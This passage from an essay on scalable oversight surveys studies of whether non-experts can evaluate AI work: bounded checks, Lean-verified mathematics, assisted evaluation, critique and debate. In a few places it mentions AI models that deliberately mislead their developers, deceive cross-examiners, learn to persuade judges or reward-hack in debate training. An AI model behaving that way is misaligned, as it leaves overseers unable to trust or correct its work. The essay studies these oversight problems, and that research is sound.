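Fischer also joked that Wentworth's argument would prove P = NP, which would mean that no problem is easier to check than to solve. Wentworth answered that complexity theory starts from an exactly stated problem, whereas clients often fail to say what they want or ask for something they don't want. Fischer then suggested that the trouble lies in specifying and verifying a solution to alignment, even if both are generally easier than finding one, and Wentworth called this fair.

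In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy gave the strongest general argument that recognising a correct idea is easier than inventing one. If it weren't, a person who had solved alignment could not persuade others any better than a person with a wrong solution, and she doesn't think this is true. But she also saw a problem with relying on explanations. Developers could train a model to explain its answers as usefully as possible, but they could test those explanations only in fields they understand, and would have to hope that the model did equally well in the field where they needed it.

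### What a novice can go by

A novice who cannot judge a piece of work may still be able to judge which expert is more likely to be right about it. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how someone who will remain a novice can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other. It lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to rate them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was writing about human experts, and each kind of evidence changes when a model is the expert and another model gives the second opinion.

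How well a novice can judge an argument depends largely on which of its statements she can check. Goldman calls these statements exoteric, and those that only experts can check esoteric. The manager can look up whether the assessment uses the right weight for the new buses, but she cannot check the formula for metal fatigue, and most of the argument will rest on statements like that. Goldman suggests that she can still learn something from a dispute between experts. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman puts much less trust in quick, smooth answers, which skilled debaters and coached witnesses can also give.

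A model's speed and fluency are useless as evidence that it is right, because models answer quickly and fluently even when they are wrong. Rebuttals also lose much of their value, because a model can nearly always write something that looks like one. The exoteric statements, which a non-expert can check, remain useful. If the bus weight is wrong, the manager has good reason to send the assessment back, regardless of how the second model evaluates the rest.

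Agreement helps only to the extent that the experts don't make the same mistakes. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than he is alone. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98.8% of the time. If the second model is a copy of the first, the figure is still 90%. If half of each model's errors are on questions the other also gets wrong, it is 94.4%. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle that agreement adds nothing unless it is independent, and the last case is an example of how partly independent agreement can add something. The manager doesn't know which figure applies to her two models. To find out, someone would have to measure how often both are wrong on the same questions about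 bridges.

A test score is the closest thing a model has to a credential. An engineering degree is good evidence of ability partly because people who pass the exams can usually do related work that the exams didn't cover, but a model with the same marks may lack abilities that any human graduate would have. If another model appraised the first, the manager must ask how reliable the appraiser is. She learns something only if the chain of appraisals ends in verdicts by human experts or in observed outcomes.

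A reason for bias is harder to see in a model than in a person. An engineer whose firm would win the contract to strengthen the bridge has an obvious reason to call it weak. A model's training may have rewarded answers that raters liked, but the manager cannot inspect that training. A second model from the same developer may have the same bias.

Of the ways non-experts judge human experts, checking their track records carries over best to AI models. An engineer may assess eighty bridges in a career, while experimenters can give a model thousands of old cases with known results. The record is weak evidence if people scored the answers by how convincing they were, or if the developer has since changed the model. Even after n independent cases without a failure, a statistician can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. So three hundred correct assessments are compatible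 with a failure rate of 1%, and lowering the limit to one in ten thousand would take about thirty thousand correct assessments.

The old cases must also resemble the new one for the track record to be useful. The manager needs some engineering expertise to judge whether three hundred motorway bridges are good evidence about a 1960s river crossing. The same objection applies to the rest of Goldman's list. A novice has to know which credentials matter and which experts are really independent, and people usually learn this by joining the field.

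### Checks that need little knowledge and checks that need all of it

Osano makes the dispute easier to resolve by examining individual checks. A bounded check confirms an answer with little effort and without redoing the work, whereas an unbounded check takes about as much competence as the work itself.

Checking an eigenvector in linear algebra is an example of a bounded check. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix A if multiplying by A only rescales it, so that Av = λv for some number λ. Students need time to learn how to find eigenvectors. But if A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and a model outputs v = (1, 1) as an eigenvector, a student only has to multiply to check it. The result is (3, 3), which is 3v, so the answer is right.

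Some bounded checks can catch errors but cannot confirm that an answer is correct. A student can reject a probability of 1.3 because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. If the model answers 0.4 and the correct answer is 0.04, the same check does not detect the error.

As an example of an unbounded check, suppose a model must predict the size of an animal population that starts at 100 and at first grows about 10% a year. It could use an exponential law, in which growth never slows, or a logistic law, in which growth slows as the population nears a ceiling, say 10,000. After ten years the two laws give about 272 and 267 animals, a difference no field survey could detect. After fifty years they give about 14,800 and 6,000. A student can confirm by substitution that each formula solves its own equation, but would need to know about the animals to decide which equation fits them.

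Osano also counts judging a proof as unbounded, because a plausible error can be harder to catch than to avoid. Osano cites evidence that undergraduates are often poor at telling whether a purported proof is valid, and may judge it by its format and symbols instead of its logic. Osano argues that AI is most tempting to use on tasks that lack bounded checks, and therefore proposes that students delegate only as much as they can verify.

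Most real work requires both kinds of check. In the bridge assessment, the manager can confirm the additions and the bus weight but not the choice of corrosion figure. Leike's bug report and Kennedy's moon landing are persuasive examples because each has a bounded check, while Wentworth's client fails because she has none. How well a non-expert can judge a whole task depends on how many of the serious errors bounded checks would catch, which differs between a program, a bridge and a research plan.

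### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should be the best case for bounded checks, and a recent release tests this. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments.

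An author using Lean writes the definitions, the exact theorem statement and every proof step in code. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows by its rules. Authors can mark a missing step with "sorry", so a reader also has to check for that word. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in August, Quartz (2026) reported that the code contained no such gaps.

A gap-free Lean proof settles whether the conclusion follows. Readers no longer have to rely on the model's prose or a referee's patience, because anyone with a computer can rerun the check. This makes Osano's hardest example, judging whether each step of a proof is valid, a bounded check.

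The computer cannot determine whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose someone translates "positive whole numbers" as Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and Lean will accept a proof that the translated statement is false. Any mathematician would catch that mistake, but a research-level statement may depend on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in one of them could make the result trivial. Comparing the formal statement with the intended one is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it takes someone who knows both the field and Lean. Wentworth's point about clients who fail to say what they want therefore applies even in mathematics.

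Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that formalising a proof doesn't establish that the result is new or that it matters. A year earlier, OpenAI researchers had mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SoylentNews reports that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, and that the website listing the problems called them "open" only because its owner knew of no solution. Formalising all ten proofs in Lean would not have exposed the mistake.

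About 42% of the main results in the October release have a formalisation, according to Techno-Science. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors, and within a day it withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used. Lean would have rejected a complete formalisation of that argument if it contained the error.

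Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits experts. The three withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, but calculating an error rate would require knowing how many manuscripts people had checked closely by then.

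Even specialists struggled to judge the results that had not been formalised. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant and only one formally verified, and said that acceptance would take time. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

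Lay readers looking for other experts' appraisals found contradictory reports. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that the group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had confirmed the breakthroughs. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them.

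### Cheaper checks and evidence about the process

Some researchers claim less for scalable oversight than Leike does. They think it is mainly useful for work that people could judge given enough time, but that AI systems produce in too great a quantity for people to review. Suppose coding models submit 10,000 changes to a program and a full review of each takes an engineer four hours. Reviewing them all would take 40,000 hours. An assistant that cut each review to fifteen minutes would reduce the total to 2,500 hours, but its usefulness would depend on how much the shorter reviews missed.

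The great advantage of the company's position is that it can check the assisted verdicts. It can pick a hundred changes at random, spend 400 hours reviewing them fully, and compare the results. The engineers doing the review don't need to surpass the model, as long as they could understand any single change given enough time.

The position partly covers even the transport manager's case. She cannot judge the assessment however long she takes, but the city could hire an engineer who can, so the intermediary would save the city the engineer's fee. The position does not cover work that nobody could judge, however much they were paid. Its defenders reply that the first AI systems to pose serious risks may not be much smarter than people. With such systems, the budget for checking each action would run out long before the actions became too hard for people to understand.

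Joe Carlsmith takes a different middle position in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025). He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can check its content or ask who wrote it and how. Researchers do both with human colleagues. They can often tell that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and this makes up for some of what they cannot check. They have less such evidence about an AI system, so they need to be better at judging its output.

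Evaluating the process means using a model's behavior on work that people can check to predict its behavior on work that nobody can check. Evidence from the model's internals may also help. A model that deliberately misleads its developers could corrupt both the behavioral and the internal evidence, so Carlsmith treats that case separately.

He also thinks the difficulty of evaluation varies by field. Evaluation is easiest where a single number measures success. It is harder in the natural sciences and mathematics, but people have a good record there because they can use experiments and formal methods. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the long-term future, people can only think and argue, and their disagreements persist. Some alignment research is conceptual in this sense. He would therefore automate the experimental part of the field first, and use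 the extra labour to test ways of evaluating the rest. He has doubts about how far assistance can extend an evaluator's abilities, since a huge team of average crowdworkers seems badly placed to judge new work in string theory, even if they divide up the task and listen to AI systems debate it. But his plan only needs research at the level of the best human experts, which he thinks is substantially easier to evaluate than superhuman work.

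Sutherland's criticisms of the October release are largely about process. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, and he would treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Both criticisms matter for how far to trust a proof that nobody has checked, but they don't affect the correctness of a proof that has passed Lean, which is valid however it was produced.

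Mathematicians could collect better evidence of this kind. Suppose they picked 100 of the unformalised manuscripts at random, checked them thoroughly, and found serious errors in eight. A reader could then expect between about 4% and 15% of the others to be seriously wrong. The manuscripts that already have Lean proofs cannot provide this estimate, because OpenAI may have formalised the clearest or most certain results first. The reader would then know how much risk she took by deferring to the model, but identifying which manuscripts were wrong would still take a mathematician.

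## A single assistant advising the evaluator

During her week with the second model, the transport manager reads the assessment, questions the assistant or reads its list of possible faults, perhaps searches online, and then decides.

Reading the assistant's advice can give the evaluator facts, but it also gives her a conclusion before she has formed one. By asking questions, she can get explanations if she knows what to ask, and she can notice a contradiction without knowing any engineering. She can also search for sources the assistant didn't write, though she may not recognise the one that would settle the question. Expertise is most easily lost when she weighs what she has collected, because an assistant that tells her how much weight to give each item is close to making the decision for her.

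### A gain of ten points

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest version, which relies only on conversation. People could freely question a chat assistant that often made mistakes. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many in specialised fields. The other had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. On both tasks, people with the assistant scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

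Five people worked on each task, and the researchers excluded one of the five who did far better unaided than the others and also beat the model. On the exam questions, for example, the excluded person scored 84% unaided and the rest 57%. The exclusion makes sense in a study of non-experts, but it leaves a very small sample of four people per task.

Participants said they had cross-examined the model by asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, or by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question. If this questioning produced the gain, people who know little about a subject can get reliable answers from an unreliable adviser.

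A later analysis of the transcripts in *Confirmation bias* casts doubt on this for the exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of being right, and people did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

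The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 65% of the time on both those and the rest. She scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 75.5%, beating the model by 10.5 points without evaluating any answer she couldn't have given herself. In general, if she knows a share k of the answers and the model is right with probability b, she beats it by k(1 − b). With a model that is right 95% of the time, her gain shrinks to 1.5 points, and it disappears if that model also knows everything she knows.

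The transcripts don't prove this explanation. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the questioning may have helped even though accuracy was lower in longer conversations. Comparing people who asked a lot with people who asked little about the same question would be a better test. The explanation also doesn't fit the story task, where nobody had time to read enough to know many answers beforehand and conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy. There, people may have combined what the model told them with what they read.

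### Questioning the assistant

The first of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* used questions that few participants could answer for themselves. The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave every participant four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The model, a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

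Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, questioned the model, and then estimated the probabilities again. The instructions recommended the cross-examination techniques from Bowman's study. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before questioning the model to 71% afterwards, but this was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

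The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well participants told right answers from wrong ones. Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them (about 38%) answered it correctly. To reach 71% overall, participants must have answered about 82% of the other questions correctly. At those rates, judging for themselves would be more accurate than always accepting the model's answer only if the model were right less than about 68% of the time, and this model was right more often than that.

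The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people had done better than the model's direct answer. In 20, the model supported the right answer this time. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. The remaining 12 had less interesting explanations, such as a participant entering the opposite of the intended answer.

The 40 conversations are the best evidence in the experiment that questioning can help someone without expertise. If a model first says that a contract needs a signature and later that it doesn't, anyone can see that one statement is wrong. But questioning only helps when the adviser contradicts itself. The researchers warn that it would probably fail against a competent deceiver, or against a model whose false beliefs are consistent with each other.

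They also looked for questioning techniques worth copying. They had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions, and set a £6 bonus for anyone whose technique raised the model's accuracy by at least ten points. Half the participants knew about the bonus, which made no detectable difference. Nobody earned it, but one person came very close, raising the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9% with unusually long exchanges. The researchers think the length gave the model more chances to reconsider its first answer. If so, the technique improved the model's answers but not the person's ability to judge them. Newer models that reason at length before they reply may gain little from it.

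Half of the participants also read a short argument for each of the two answers before asking questions. This made them more cautious. Their conversations multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by about 2.9 on average, compared with about 5 for participants who had seen no arguments. They also did better on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall, participants who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned tests found no significant benefit.

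Participants had little to check the model against except its own replies. They spent about seven minutes on each question and, as paid online volunteers, may not have tried very hard. The second experiment addressed all three problems.

### Searching after reading the answer

For this experiment, the researchers hired 106 British freelancers who had done well on a short trial, and paid them $17.50 a question for 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered much the same topics as before. Participants first gave their probabilities, then read an answer written by GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) and gave new ones. They knew that most but not all of these answers were right, and 36 of the 48 were. Participants then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without chatbots, and gave their final probabilities.

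Half of them also received a list of six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. One test item was to choose between two Lojban translations, differing by one word, of a sentence about crying at a funeral. GPT-4 had translated one of those words as "cry" and the other as "scream", and its list included looking up both. Anyone with a dictionary can do that, but few questions about surgery or the law of evidence can be checked so easily.

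The lists didn't help. People who received them were right 73% of the time and people who didn't were right 74% of the time, while someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have been right 75% of the time. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, were also right 73% of the time.

The averages don't show that scores varied far less among the people who had read GPT-4's answers than among the ten without AI. Those who had read the answers scored within a few points of the model itself. Of the ten without AI, two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored only 50% and 58%. If most people ended up adopting GPT-4's answers, we would expect their scores to cluster this way. Seeing the answers might also have kept some people from finding better ones, but the group without AI, which the researchers recruited separately,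 is too small to show this.

In the most troubling result, *Confirmation bias* reports that people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and on average more confident still after researching it, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use.

Some increase in confidence after a fruitless search is reasonable. Suppose a search exposes one wrong answer in ten and never casts doubt on a right one. If a careful person thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that an answer is right and her search finds nothing against it, the odds rise to about 3.3 to 1. This will happen with nine out of ten wrong answers, but with the tenth her confidence will fall by far more than it rose in the other nine cases together. If people weigh evidence correctly, their average confidence in wrong answers, which the experiment measured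 by the logarithm of the odds, should therefore fall. Instead it rose, so participants as a group must have given too much weight to what they found, too little weight to what they should have found, or both. The experiment had only twelve wrong answers, and the evidence online may have been unusually misleading for some of them.

Participants' notes suggest how this happened. Several looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing, and took this as support. One found a legal question hard to understand even after researching it, and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". A reader must understand which rule applies, and whether an exception defeats it, to see that a source contradicts an answer about the law of evidence. Someone who lacks that understanding may miss the contradiction even with the relevant page open.

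GPT-4's lists were also poor guides to its own mistakes. For each of the twelve wrong answers, an expert judged which of the six suggested questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the truth. Every list had at least one such question, but only 39% of all the questions met this standard, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority did. In the first wave of the experiment, people with the lists did slightly worse than people without them (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in a second, smaller wave, in which participants earned $15 for each correct answer and could research for longer.

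The researchers then tried to teach a later model, GPT-4o, the skill of the two best unaided searchers. They trained it on 72 records of how these two people had done their research, and had it generate similar records for new questions. GPT-4o answered no better with the generated records than when asked directly.

*Confirmation bias* tested two simple kinds of help, on questions with two possible answers and with non-expert judges, and says that these negative results reveal little about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. The models date from 2023 and are very weak by present standards. A current model might write much better checklists, but it would also be right more often, which makes deference harder to beat. When the paper was published, the researchers knew of no public test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy by a modern frontier model.

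### Giving people the questions they are better at

Research on earlier kinds of AI found a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people worked with an AI system. According to *Confirmation bias*, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination usually outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It tended to do worse than the better of the two on tasks that required a decision, and better on tasks that required creating something.

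Evaluation requires a decision, and scalable oversight is for systems that are better than their evaluators, so both findings are discouraging for assisted evaluation. However, they are weak evidence about current models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these experiments predate frontier language models and that many used simple classifiers. The results also varied widely, and about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular combination. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear overall effect in either direction.

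If people help only where they are better than the AI, a developer could try to find those cases and send people only those. Jain and colleagues did this with fact-checking. They took 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. People working without it were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% by majority vote.

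The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed with its final verdict. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the majority vote of the unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone.

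Jain and colleagues then tested whether the fact-checker could still help people judge the sentences that were hard for it, by showing different groups different parts of its output. The most complete versions, with quotations, reasoning and a verdict, helped most when the verdict was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they brought no significant gain overall. The best version contained only the search results and the quotations. It raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. When people had this kind of help, the combined system's accuracy reached 91.3%.

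The quotations probably worked because each reader still had to compare them with the sentence and decide. An assistant that gives fluent reasoning has already made the comparison for the reader, and it gives reasoning for its wrong verdicts too. But comparing a sentence with a quotation takes little expertise. Even with the relevant page of a bridge manual, the manager might not know whether its corrosion figures apply to her river.

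The method also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. If a false belief appears in all 50 runs, the system can't distinguish it from knowledge and would never send that sentence to a person.

Even the gain from quotations didn't last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who had by then had more practice, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the complete version, with verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate than they were without help. An evaluator's accuracy with a given assistant can therefore change even if the assistant doesn't, and a single test cannot show this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in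 medicine, and found that only 51 took account of how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

### Real faults and invented ones

In classic 2022 experiments on critique by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw a model's critiques of text summaries found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than people who worked without them (described in *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). The task suited critique well, because anyone who can read can check a summary against the original text.

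Critics also invent faults, and a critic that reports more real ones tends to invent more too. Suppose an assessment has five real faults. A cautious critic lists two of them and nothing else, while a bolder critic lists four of them along with six that don't exist. An engineer would prefer the bolder critic, because he can dismiss the invented faults in a few minutes. The manager can't tell which of the ten faults are real. If she sends back every assessment that gets a long list, she will catch more unsound ones but also reject sound ones, because the critic invents faults in those just as readily.

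OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to find errors in computer code, shows how hard it is for people to improve on an AI assistant's work. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Its developers also reported a trade-off between finding more errors and inventing ones that weren't there.

Most experiments record only whether the evaluator's verdict was right. Suppose a critic complains that the bridge assessment cites an outdated manual, and the manager sends it back for that reason. The assessment is unsound because of its corrosion figure, but her verdict still counts as correct. If the next assessment has the same figure and cites the current manual, she will accept it. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers cannot be as confident that an oversight method will work on harder problems if they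 don't know whether its judges find the actual errors.

*FindTheFlaws* tests whether a judge can first tell if a worked solution is flawed and then name the error. The solutions cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, and some are correct while others are flawed. Experts have marked or described the errors in the flawed solutions, except in one set of programming problems.

Models that are similarly good at judging whether a solution is correct can differ in how well they name its errors. In the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, three models were about equally good at telling correct from flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions, but one of them, GPT-4o, was clearly worse at naming the errors. An experiment that recorded only verdicts would not have shown this difference. On a set of medical questions, the best model named the error in 80% of flawed solutions,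 while a single clinician did so in 34%. On the science questions, the best model did so in 69%.

One part of the programming set comes closest to the case of a critic that is right for the wrong reason. Each item in it is an argument that correctly classifies a program as right or wrong but gives a flawed explanation. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of cases, and human programmers did so in 26%. Recchia and colleagues caution that the experts agreed poorly with one another on these items, so some may be ambiguous. Still, even people who know the field often miss a bad argument for a correct conclusion, and someone who knows only the conclusion and the argument is even less likely to notice the problem.

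The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. People or models planted many of the flaws, and these may differ from the errors of a model that has learned to persuade its judges. A model also decided whether each named error matched the expert's description, and it may have favoured certain ways of describing errors.

### Passing on what experts can't put into words

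All these assistants try to help with one piece of work at a time. An assistant could instead teach the evaluator something she can use on every piece of work. This is hard because much of what experts know is tacit. They can use this knowledge but can't fully describe it, like the engineer who doubts a corrosion figure before she can say why.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could write down how expert teachers decide what to say to a student. The researchers used real online conversations in which a child had just made an arithmetic mistake. Each conversation came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. GPT-4o read examples of both and wrote a list of steps for deciding how to respond. The researchers compared this list with a three-step guide that an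 earlier team had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics. One group received GPT-4o's steps, another received the guide from the interviews, a third received steps that GPT-4o had written without seeing any conversations, and a fourth received no guidance. Each person wrote replies to five mistakes, such as a child's answer of 99 when asked for 6 times 9 plus 2. Each group had between 85 and 99 people after the researchers excluded those who had not followed the instructions or paid attention.

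The steps drawn from the conversations brought novices' replies closer to the experts' replies than the guide the experts wrote did. This is evidence that some practised skill can pass to a novice through a text, and that a model can sometimes write that text better than the experts can. The method needs only a record of what the experts did, not an explanation from them.

It is less clear how much this helps an evaluator. The novices wrote replies but were not asked to judge other people's, and a person can follow good steps without being able to recognise when they don't apply. The novices also already had the subject knowledge, since nearly any adult can work out 6 times 9 plus 2. According to Cho and colleagues, the steps mainly captured how experts communicate with a child. The scores relied on ratings by GPT-4o and covered whether replies were useful, caring and human-sounding. Experienced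 tutors rated a sample as a check, but a model that both writes the advice and scores the results may reward its own preferences.

The method also needs recorded decisions by people who are good at the task. The city may well have decades of engineers' comments on bridge assessments, and a model could turn them into a useful guide for the manager. No such record would exist for work that no person can judge.

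*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) is a second study, in which the assistant did the work itself. It gave 20 professionals a task that a large software company had used in hiring data scientists. Some of the participants were data scientists, while others were designers, product managers or software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company, with help from an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

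The instructions included a notice that the data didn't record which employees had left. Participants therefore had to invent a substitute and think about what it could show. Without guidance, the agent produced a circular solution. For instance, it might define employees who attend few meetings as likely leavers, then use meeting attendance to predict who will leave. This prediction scores above 90% because it recovers its own definition, so it gives no information about who will actually leave. The finished notebook of code and charts still looks complete and professional.

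Eleven of the 20 notebooks contained this mistake. Participants who left more of the work to the agent finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the task into parts, questioned the agent's assumptions and checked its output, and they tended to finish less. People who trusted the agent more felt more confident and found the work less demanding, but their notebooks were no better.

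Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses for larger studies. With 20 people, it is hard to separate the effect of delegating from the effect of knowing less, since novices both delegated more and had more trouble evaluating the results. The time limit may also have led some people to submit work they doubted. But a lack of information can't explain the eleven circular notebooks, because the instructions told everyone that the data didn't show who had left. People still had to work out what that implied when they saw a finished-looking notebook with 90% accuracy.

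## Two assistants arguing opposite sides

The transport manager would not have questioned the corrosion figure on page 19, but she may not need to if another model does. Suppose the city gives her a third model and instructs it to argue that the bridge cannot carry the buses. It tells her that the figure is too low for a river crossing of that age. The second model, which defends the assessment, replies that the figure comes from a recent inspection. The third model answers that the inspectors looked only at the deck, not the girders underneath. The manager can now check in the inspection report which parts of the bridge they examined.

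The evaluator could not have found the flaw on page 19 herself, but she only had to recognise it once the argument reached a question she could answer. A critic working alone could also have pointed it out, but she could not have distinguished it from flaws the critic had invented. In a debate, the opposing assistant has a reason to expose invented flaws.

### The advantage of the true side

The second model might instead have replied that the figure is normal for painted steel, and the third that this kind of paint fails early near water. The manager can't check either statement, so she will probably go with whichever case seems stronger. In that case, debate works only if true arguments are, on average, more persuasive than false ones. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

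In a simple model, a judge's accuracy depends on how much stronger the case for the right answer looks to her. Suppose it looks stronger by d standard deviations on average, and that her impressions of the two cases vary normally and independently with equal spread. If she picks the case that looks stronger, she is right with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. She is right 76% of the time when d is 1 and 57% when d is 0.25. When d is zero she is right half the time, and when false cases look stronger on average, she is right less than half the time.

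The evaluator in the earlier worked example, who accepted 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, has a d of about 1 under the same assumptions. If she saw a right and a wrong answer side by side, she would pick the right one about 77% of the time without any debate. Because the debater defending the wrong answer can also attack the right one, debate improves on this only if exposing a real flaw lowers her opinion of the wrong answer more than alleging an invented flaw lowers her opinion of the right one.

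Mathematicians have proved results about idealised debates, but whether truth has this advantage with actual judges has to be tested empirically. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a debater rewarded for convincing a weaker judge of the truth learned to do so only slowly, which is a discouraging sign.

### Arguments about a hidden text

In most early experiments, the judge had to answer a reading comprehension question about a long text, and debaters who had read the text argued for different answers. Kenton and colleagues report that Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried one-turn and two-turn debates between people, and that neither made human judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) then got better verdicts with language models as debaters.

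In the experiments that found a gain, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not read, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. If the question is why a character left home, one confirmed sentence from the story may settle it, because the judge is able to answer the question and lacks only the passage. The transport manager, however, already has all forty pages of the assessment. If the third model accurately quotes page 19 and the second accurately quotes a bridge manual, she still won't know which quotation decides the matter.

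Kenton and colleagues, who used models as judges, therefore added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and science where the judge and debaters saw the same material. On tasks where only the debaters saw the text, judges did better with debate than alone, but judges given the text did better still. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

In another version of the experiment, one debater chose its own side. When a lone consultant chose its answer, the judge believed it equally often whether the choice was right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices but also a few more of the right ones. Whether an opponent makes the judge more accurate overall depends on how often the model is right. Suppose an opponent raises the share of wrong answers the judge rejects from 40% to 60%, and lowers the share of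 right answers it accepts from 90% to 85%. The judge's verdicts become more accurate if the model is right less than 80% of the time, and less accurate if it is right more often.

### What 57.6% means

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test with human judges, and analyses the verdicts of 507 people across five experiments. The researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false, on each of ten scientific and technical topics that few lay people know well, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the country funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

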